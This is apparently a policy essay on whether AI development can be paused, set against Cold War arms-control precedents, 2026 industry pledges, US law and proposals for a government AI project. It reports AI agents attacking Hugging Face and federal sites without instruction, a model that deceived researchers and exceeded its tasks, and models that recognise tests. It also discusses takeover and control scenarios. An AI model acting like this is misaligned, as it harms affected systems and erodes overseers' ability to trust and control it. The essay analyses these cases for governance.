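Many Soviet officials believed that the United States had a secret program too. American intelligence had encouraged this belief. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviets false information about American chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement in 1969, a double agent told the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its biological program. The White House and the CIA learned of the deception only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

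Historians disagree about how much harm the deception did. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, summarising a book by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, reports that the deception may have reinforced a belief the Soviets already held. Bangor Daily News' *Book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) says the same book claims that officials increased anthrax production because they thought the Americans were doing so. After interviewing Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. The Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the deception, but they are too late to show what officials thought in 1971.

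The lack of inspection probably mattered more. Soviet officials were hiding weapons work in civilian institutes, so they could easily imagine Americans doing the same, and the treaty gave the United States no way to prove otherwise. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed the United States had a weapons program until he toured its former weapons sites in December 1991 and found them abandoned or converted.

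### Orders to stop and orders to hide

A central government can use its authority to keep an agreement or to hide that it is breaking one, and Gorbachev did both at the same time. In August 1985 he stopped Soviet nuclear tests, although the United States refused to join him and exploded more than 20 weapons while he waited. In 1986 he let American scientists set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site. He resumed testing in February 1987, after almost 19 months. All that time, his government was breaking another promise by running the biological weapons program. Of the two promises, he kept the one that foreigners could check, which suggests that verification matters more than the type of government. Verification would matter for any agreement on AI too.

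Secrecy also made the biological program harder for Soviet leaders to stop. In November 1986 officials proposed destroying the weapons stocks while keeping the rest of the program, but apparently nobody began destroying them until late 1989. Military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo. Yeltsin seems to have thought he could abolish the program by decree, but the people he needed to carry out the decree had advised him to continue the work.

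Democracies can also cheat, or come close to it. The American experiments at Los Alamos, the British trials in Australia and the CIA's hidden shellfish toxin all escaped public notice for years. They were much smaller than the Soviet biological program, and the two sets of nuclear experiments arguably broke no promise. The United States did hide the enormous Manhattan Project during wartime, but in peacetime an American program the size of Biopreparat would have had to keep dozens of sites secret from Congress, reporters and its own former employees for two decades.

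An open political system has more trouble making a halt last, because each president can reverse the previous one and the Senate can reject a treaty. Eisenhower could not commit Kennedy to the moratorium. Most presidents since Eisenhower have at least spoken in favour of a complete test ban, according to the National Security Archive's *The Test Ban Challenge*, but the Senate refused to ratify the one that President Clinton signed in 1996. Even so, the United States went more than 30 years without a nuclear test after Congress imposed a halt in 1992. By then the Cold War had ended and the military had less need of new designs.

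### Why some halts lasted

| Halt | Could rivals check it? | What the military gave up | Support at home | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958 | In the air, but poorly underground | All full nuclear tests | Weapons officials opposed it on both sides | Lasted 34 months |
| Test ban, 1963 | Yes | Little, since it could test underground | Strong in the Senate, with some support from Soviet weapon designers | The three original signatories kept it |
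| American biological weapons, 1969 | No | A weapon it valued little | Broad | No sign of a later offensive program |
| Soviet biological weapons, 1972 | No | A weapon that senior officials wanted | Little among those with power | Never observed |
| Gorbachev's test moratorium, 1985 | Mostly | All full nuclear tests, while its rival continued | Gorbachev favoured it and the military did not | Lasted almost 19 months |
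| American underground tests, 1992 | Mostly | Less than during the Cold War | Congress imposed it | Lasted more than 30 years |

In all three lasting halts in the table, the military gave up relatively little and political support was strong. Rivals could check two of them. The American biological halt lasted without inspection, so a country can keep its promise without verification. But the Soviets did not believe the American promise, and verification might have persuaded them.

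As the 1958 moratorium showed, verification could warn one side that the other had broken a halt, but it could not stop a side that wanted to resume. Kennedy knew about the first Soviet explosion almost immediately and could respond within two weeks, whereas his successors did not learn the full size of the Soviet biological weapons program for nearly two decades.

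## Can the United States slow down its AI companies?

No federal law clearly authorizes officials to make an AI company slow down its research. During 2026 the leading companies slowed down only when they chose to, and they kept releasing new models. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for a slower race, but President Trump has rejected the idea. Three proposals in Congress would let the government block dangerous models, but only one would let it limit how fast the technology advances.

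### From the employees' statement to Amodei's plan

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 2026, asked for an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but not yet for a slowdown itself. Its 1,171 signatories said that the leading companies might be close to automating their own research, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

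In July the public also learned that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face without being told to. OpenAI paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026).

In his September essay, Amodei gave the attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His other reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. He thought this had been drastically speeding up progress since the summer.

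Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Third, the United States would seek an agreement with China. He committed Anthropic only to the first step, which it could take alone.

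Karpf noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk, who controls the AI developer xAI, both responded favourably. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a slowdown on its terms might also have protected its lead. That is a good reason for someone else to set the terms, but not a reason to reject a slowdown.

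### An accord without penalties

Trump told reporters in late September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and wanted to stay ahead, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). His administration had favored a voluntary approach since at least June, when he signed an executive order encouraging developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to new models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The government kept the resulting review process confidential, and in September a group of advocates used the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask Trump to publish it.

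On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, listed the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

1. They monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, both in training and in use.
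2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

These layers could help with the early steps from a warning to a halt, because more people would look for danger and the board would hear about it. But the accord has no speed limit or penalty, and the signatories did not agree on any finding that would oblige them to stop. Trump called it morally binding. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", and Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

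### Anthropic's 14 days

Amodei (2026) went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that stopping AI development was infeasible and undesirable, and proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He used "full" to mean that AI builds its own successors without human intervention or understanding.

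Under the speed limit, a company that finished a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the main reasons were to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend.

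The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the delay had let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. If so, it is a rare case of a developer slowing down before an accident at its own company, although the attack on Hugging Face had frightened the whole industry. In October, Anthropic also kept its promise about evaluators by agreeing to let METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, assess its models and safety practices.

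A wait delays research by less than its full length, because the company can keep working with its older models. If research goes twice as fast with the new model as with the old one, researchers spend a 14-day wait doing work that would have taken seven days with the new model, so the company loses seven days. The table applies the same calculation to other cases.

| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the old | Time lost in a 14-day wait | In a 60-day wait | In a 90-day wait |
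|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

Little is therefore lost by waiting while each new model helps only a little, and the wait has most of its effect if AI starts to improve itself very quickly. If each generation were needed to build the next, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four. The wait is more a safeguard against sudden, very rapid progress than a way to slow the present race.

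### Too little, or too risky

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Amodei's offer is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposed that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point where nobody can stop it. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. He called even this optimistic because it assumes no progress during the waits. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the waits would add 42 days.

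Amodei's figures support part of this criticism. In September he wrote that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic's six-week delay and one 14-day wait add up to eight weeks. At 90 days a generation, gaining one year would take at least four generations.

Häggström's deeper disagreement is about acting alone. He thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. Amodei has answered this kind of argument by saying that a careful company at the front makes the others more careful. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. The two men differ most over how likely that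 is and whether a rival would take Anthropic's place.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, described a much more drastic slowdown in its scenario *AI 2027* (2025). In the ending where people keep control, the leading American company shuts down its most capable model, goes back to an older one, and then builds new models whose reasoning its staff can read. In the scenario, AI goes from outperforming the best programmers to superintelligence in only about nine months. At that pace, a few 14-day waits would leave little time to find out whether a model was deceiving its makers.

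Officials who worry about China object that an American law would not bind Chinese laboratories, so slowing American companies would help Chinese ones catch up. Amodei accepts part of this argument, since he wants to keep restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But Trump's claim that the United States leads "by a lot" weakens his own case against a short delay, because a country with a large lead could pause briefly and still be ahead. The objection is much stronger if the lead is only a few months.

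### What the companies released meanwhile

On 25 September, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. It also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) reports that in internal tests the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

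Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October after only 11 days, which would mean that the pause began several days before OpenAI announced it. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not tell the public until 23 October that it had resumed, with tighter security and no internet access for the models. If training did resume on 1 October, outsiders believed for three weeks that it was still paused.

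| 2026 | Steps to slow down | New models |
|---|---|---|
| September | OpenAI pauses training and cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna |
| October | Anthropic agrees to assessment by METR | Gemini 4 Carbon, for selected users |
| November | Anthropic delays pretraining and announces its 14-day wait | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Gemini 4 Neon |

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. It was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Google had signed the accord almost exactly seven weeks earlier, so it was speeding up its releases after signing. OpenAI took about two months to replace the model it had cancelled, much as a drug company with several candidates moves on from a weak one.

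Release dates lag behind decisions because companies began much of the work on these models before September. Anthropic's later start on pretraining won't affect what it sells until 2027. So the releases don't prove that the promises were empty, but they give no sign yet that the industry has slowed.

Commercial pressure may explain some of this. Anthropic went public in November at $83 a share, and the price had fallen below that in the week before Amodei's essay. It rose about 8% in early trading on the day he announced the six-week delay. Many things move a share price, but investors evidently did not panic over the delay.

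### What happened to the promises to pause

The companies had made stronger promises before. In Seoul in May 2024, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and others pledged not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. Several wrote similar clauses into their safety frameworks, the documents that describe how they will handle dangerous capabilities.

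Most of the changes since then have made a halt depend on what competitors do. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that some of its safeguards would protect society only if all the relevant developers adopted them, and it described those safeguards as recommendations to the industry. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such adjustment publicly, and it kept a rule to halt development of models with "critical" capabilities until it had worked out adequate protections.

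Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company to pause if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 it dropped that promise. Time reported that the company would delay development only if its leaders thought both that Anthropic led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors pressed ahead. Nine months later the company adopted a wait that applies whatever its rivals do, but that sets it back by a fixed amount, much less than the original pause could have.

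This history supports the employees' claim that companies find it hard to stop alone. Promises that set no limit on what a company could lose weakened as the technology approached the point where they might apply. A 14-day promise is easier to keep because the company knows in advance what it will lose.

### What the law already allows

Nobody in the United States needs a licence to train an AI model, so officials have no licence to suspend. Driverless cars, by contrast, need California's permission to operate in the state, which is why California could bar Waymo from its freeways.

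Companies that want to slow down together face the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict trade. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. A good motive may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe work. AI companies could probably agree on how to test models, since courts are more lenient towards safety standards, but an agreement on when to train or release them would be much riskier. A single company's decision to wait, such as Anthropic's, doesn't raise this problem.

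The government could reduce the risk in three ways:

- The Justice Department could tell companies in advance that it did not intend to sue over a particular plan, though private plaintiffs still could.
- The president could approve a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives companies an antitrust defence for such agreements. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies, but holding back a technology would be a new use.
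- Congress could pass an exemption.

Emergency powers are a doubtful way to force a halt. The Defense Production Act lets the president give priority to government orders and allocate materials for national defence. In 2023 President Biden used it in an executive order that made developers report on very large training runs, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ordering a company to stop training would stretch the act much further, and the company would sue. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War.

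States have gone furthest in regulating frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking their own framework, but it cannot forbid them to train or release a model. The fine is trivial for such companies. Penalizing broken frameworks may also discourage strict promises, because a company that never promised to pause cannot be fined for failing to do so. Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed.

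Federal officials can also punish deception. The Federal Trade Commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives in October, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The commission could perhaps bring a case against a company that announced a waiting period and secretly ignored it, but it could not require the company to announce one.

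### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compares three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What it adds | Chief weakness as a brake |
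|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | A regulator that could block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before a company releases an advanced model | Companies can use a model in their own research before they release it |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions, and limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

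Approval before release would work well against a model that criminals might misuse, but less well against recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the company. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei has asked for, but even if Trump signed it in January 2027, most of it would not take effect until mid-2028. Amodei forecast that a swarm that could take over the internet would appear between March and September 2027.

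None of these proposals is likely to pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January, and any unpassed bill will have to start again in the next Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, which improves the chances of a strong law, but they would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto.

### What regulators would have to measure

A limit on computing power is the easiest kind to check, because training a large model takes thousands of chips in a large building. But it might not slow progress enough. Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, 4 December 2026) that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

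That number matters because SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Some of the most capable models may therefore fall below the threshold. Anthropic would still have duties under the law if any of its models exceeded the threshold, but a newer company with efficient methods might have none.

A fixed compute cap would also weaken every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient annually. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. To hold capabilities steady, regulators would have to halve the cap roughly every four and a half months.

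Efficiency might grow more slowly under a cap, since researchers find better algorithms partly by running large experiments. Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A limit on all the computing a company uses for research might therefore work better than a limit on each training run. It would be harder to enforce, because companies can switch the same chips between running experiments and serving customers.

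Regulators could limit capabilities directly, but they would then depend on tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than its predecessor did, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, so a low score would be weak evidence that the model was safe.

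The effect of AI on research itself is the hardest to measure. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The situation may have changed, or the company's two statements may have used different definitions. Either way, nobody could enforce a limit by relying on what companies say about themselves.

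Enforcing even a simple waiting period requires inside knowledge of the company. Someone has to decide when training ended, whether the new model is capable enough for the rule to apply, and whether staff or automated agents used it for forbidden research during the wait. Only a person who can see the company's internal records could check for that research, which is why Amodei put embedded evaluators first in his plan.

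### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn a lot from employees, and in October a dispute began over what employees may tell them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

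The researchers disputed this account and accused OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he answered that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

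Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a confidentiality rule while passing on what an evaluator needed to know. A company has good reasons for such rules, since details of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. But if the company alone decides which disclosures are legitimate, it can also use the rules to hide bad news. Without the investigation's findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the company was protecting sensitive details or hiding bad news here.

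OpenAI's version was harder to accept because ten days earlier The New York Times had reported that the company's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. In that case, the warnings had reached people who had the authority to act but did not.

California's SB 53 forbids large AI developers to punish safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The law does not list outside evaluators such as METR among those recipients. Evaluators with employee-like access could read company records themselves, so they would depend less on individual employees. But as long as that access is voluntary, a company that dislikes their findings can end it.

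## Would a single government AI project be easier to pause?

If the United States had one government AI project instead of several competing companies, a single order could stop all its frontier work. No company would have to worry about falling behind the others if it slowed down. But the government would probably create such a project to beat China, and the people in charge might then be less willing to give the order. No government has tried this, so the arguments rest on proposals, older programs and reasoning about incentives.

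### The Genesis Mission

The closest thing the United States has to a single government AI project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 with the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). He called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Other members of his administration also compared it to the Apollo moon program, according to McKenzie's *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (2025).

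The Genesis Mission applies AI to science and does not take over the frontier AI companies. The Energy Department plans to link the supercomputers, data and instruments of its 17 national laboratories into one platform, where researchers can train scientific models and use AI agents to test hypotheses. The goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, according to the department's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). AI companies can join as partners while continuing to build their own models.

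Trump's order sets several deadlines for starting work but has no provision for stopping it. It gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them. The secretary must report every year on progress, users, partnerships and any further powers the Mission needs, but the required topics do not include accidents or dangerous results. The order has rules on cybersecurity and vetting users, but it does not specify what finding should make the department pause or who would decide. This gap matters because the Mission covers biotechnology and may use robotic laboratories that AI directs.

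Ending the Mission would be legally simple. A president can revoke an executive order, and LawAI, a legal research group, pointed out that this one could not provide new money or legal authority. Congress could also refuse to fund the work.

Taking over the frontier companies would be a much larger step. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at every kind of mental work. The government might not need to buy the companies. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that it could use the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Whether the act allows this in practice is disputed.

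A government with enough power to stop an AI company can also order it to drop limits it has set on the use of its AI. In February 2026, the US government threatened to use the act to make Anthropic loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the end of the week to accept the Pentagon's terms (Rozenshtein, 2026).

### Why one project might stop more easily

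The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that a leading developer has less room to pause if others are close behind. A single project would have no American rival. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that such a project could set one list of thresholds for pausing, without the risk that a less careful company would profit from ignoring them.

The project might also have a longer lead over China. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, explains that pooling the companies' chips could speed up American development. The United States could then go more slowly later, when AI passes human level and the danger is greatest, without falling behind China.

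Barnett and Scher oppose a national project in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), but they acknowledge that having fewer developers would also make a halt simpler to organise. One official could stop work that several chief executives now control.

Better security would help the leading country keep its lead. A rival that steals a model immediately catches up to that version, so the victim has less time to pause than it thinks. A single project would have fewer systems to secure and better access to government protection. But it would also be a more tempting target, and if it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies had.

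Forethought doubts that ending competition between American companies would make as much difference as it seems. Regulation could slow the companies without merging them, and teams inside a single project might still race each other. Competition can also improve safety, because companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible.

### If China centralizes too

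The argument about the lead depends on what China does. Suppose American developers would reach a dangerous level of capability in 24 months and Chinese developers in 30, and that pooling their chips would make the Americans 25% faster. The table shows how the lead changes if China also speeds up.

| American speed-up | Chinese speed-up | United States arrives after | China arrives after | American lead |
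|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24 months | 30 months | 6 months |
| 25% | None | 19.2 months | 30 months | 10.8 months |
| 25% | 10% | 19.2 months | 27.3 months | 8.1 months |
| 25% | 25% | 19.2 months | 24 months | 4.8 months |

If both countries speed up equally, the lead shrinks, because both finish sooner. In this example the United States gains time to pause only if China speeds up by less than about 19%. Even then, the dangerous models arrive almost five months earlier, leaving less time to prepare for them.

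Forethought expects that an American project would lead China to speed up and try harder to steal American models. It says China might also try to slow the United States, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. A shortage of computing power could limit how much China speeds up. But the American project might also gain less than 25%, since a government project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive than competing companies.

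### A project created to win

Even with a longer lead, an American project might not pause. Forethought warns that slowing down at the crucial moment would be politically harder for a project whose purpose was to beat China. The Manhattan Project continued against a new enemy after Germany was no longer a threat, and the leaders of an AI project could always cite the next Chinese model as a reason to keep going.

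Outsiders would also find it harder to object. Today, each company's competitors employ people who understand frontier AI and have a reason to expose a rival's mistakes. A single project would employ most of these people, and whoever ran it could forbid them to discuss its work publicly.

The project's leaders might also become too powerful for anyone to stop. They could keep the most advanced AI for themselves, since no competitor would force them to sell it. They could also secretly train it to be loyal to them, and few outsiders would have the skill to detect this. Forethought asks what would make such a project respect its checks and balances once it had this much power. A legal right to halt the work would do little if the project's leaders could ignore it.

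For these reasons, Forethought's best guess is that centralizing would do more harm than good, though it stresses that this is very uncertain. The conclusion depends partly on its researchers' views that the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals is below 10%, a lower estimate than many of their colleagues give, and that the government could regulate competing companies fairly well. Someone who thinks catastrophe is more likely, or good regulation less likely, could accept the rest of the argument and still prefer a single project.

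Events in 2026 count against the second judgement, since Congress has passed no law to slow the companies down. But they aren't evidence that a government project would have been more cautious, because the president who refused to put "brakes" on AI would have been in charge of it.

Forethought also describes a compromise in which the companies stay separate but need a central body's approval before they train a significantly more capable model. That would let one authority halt the work without controlling the AI. I find this more promising than a merger, at least if the approving body has no duty to win a race.

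### Letting any employee stop the work

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralize AI development, but has written the most detailed plan for pausing a centralized project. The project's three priorities would be to keep assessing how hard it is to control systems smarter than people, stay able to abandon a fast race if it proves unsafe, and plan from the start for what happens after AGI arrives.

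The plan has seven safety features:

1. Staff report dangerous capabilities quickly and have a protected way to dissent.
2. The project sets limits in advance and has procedures for pausing when a model crosses them.
3. A board of technical experts has legally binding authority over the riskiest decisions.
4. An audit team checks the safety work, while a separate team estimates the risk.
5. An intelligence division tracks foreign progress and plans for crises.
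6. A separate project develops ways to verify an international agreement.
7. The project limits how much research it hands over to AI.

In an emergency, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by contacting a designated senior colleague, whose only task would be to carry out the request. This colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee might then have an hour to send a justification to the audit and risk teams. If they found the threat credible, the case would go to the board and a senior official within several more hours, and the board would make the final decision.

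Car workers at Toyota have a similar power to stop a production line. A saboteur could misuse this power, so the plan requires longer pauses to be approved by more senior people. Employees could instead be allowed only to request a pause, but that might be too slow if a model became dangerous within hours.

The president could also order an immediate halt. The order would have to go through the designated colleague inside the project, because the data centre would be cut off from outside networks for security.

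Restarting would be harder than stopping, because the technical team would have to give the board a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that continuing was acceptably safe) and more than a simple majority of the board would have to agree. The board would apply the same test before training began, after the first stage of training, before staff used the model internally and before anyone gave it new permissions. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a convincing safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses would probably be necessary.

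These rules would have helped with the failures at NASA and Chernobyl. Engineers could stop without first persuading their managers, and the managers would have to prove that it was safe to continue. The intelligence division would be separate from the people building the AI, so the builders could not exaggerate China's progress to justify hurrying.

The board is the weak point, because Congress would have to give it more power than comparable bodies have had. The committee that advised on the first atomic bombs could only make recommendations, and the Energy Department can reject the advice of the board that oversees safety at its nuclear weapons sites. The closest precedent is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which makes binding rules for civilian reactors, but it doesn't regulate a technology that presidents see as the way to win a race with China. A president who wanted to resume could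 pressure the board's members or ask Congress to change the law.

### When a lead becomes a threat

A long lead would give the United States time to pause, but it might also frighten China into attacking. This is one of the main arguments in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) against racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond people at nearly every mental task. The paper assumes for the sake of argument that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this, and it argues that racing under those conditions is extremely dangerous.

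A lead large enough to allow a pause is also the kind that rivals have most reason to fear. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the leader's data centres or chip factories before the AI was finished. If spying was easy, it might steal the technology instead, and the lead would disappear. A rival that thought it could still win would have little reason to attack, but then the race would be too close for either side to stop and check its work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives a related warning that an AI race would increase the chance of war over Taiwan.

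Katzke and Futerman describe two further dangers. AI could overpower the world's armies only if it improved extremely fast, which is also when people would find it hardest to control. And if the country kept control of it, the few people in charge of the AI could use it to overpower their own government.

The paper concludes that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In the paper's numerical example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

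Suppose a government thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will hold back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, while racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is greater than 1/9, or about 11%.

The result depends on how much a country gains by racing alone. If officials valued that at 12 instead of 2, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. The disagreement therefore largely concerns whether a country could win the race and keep control of what it built. Officials who believe it could will not find the argument convincing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to examine how self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

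If Katzke and Futerman are right, the United States should not start a race for superintelligence, even with a plan to pause. Their objection applies less to a project that aimed for a modest lead and let China monitor its work, but it would have to give up much of its secrecy.

### Four possible futures

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that thinks building superintelligence soon would likely cause human extinction. They compare four ways governments could respond to advanced AI. In the first, countries together build the means to halt AI development and eventually use them. In the second, the American government races ahead with a national project. The third continues today's light regulation. In the fourth, countries slow one another down by threatening sabotage. The table gives their ratings of the risks.

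| Scenario | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or bad values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are the two researchers' judgements. They rate the national project no better than light regulation at preventing loss of control, even though it could apply safeguards centrally and would have fewer developers to halt. They expect the project to be so rushed that staff would have little time to notice problems. A lead of a few months would also be too short if the hardest safety problems took years or decades to solve.

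Barnett and Scher suggest that if a national project recognised the danger, it could turn into a program to enforce a global halt. Its staff would already know how to monitor chips and protect models. But its leaders would have to give up their own power, and Barnett and Scher leave open what would motivate them to do so.

### Shareholders instead of a state project

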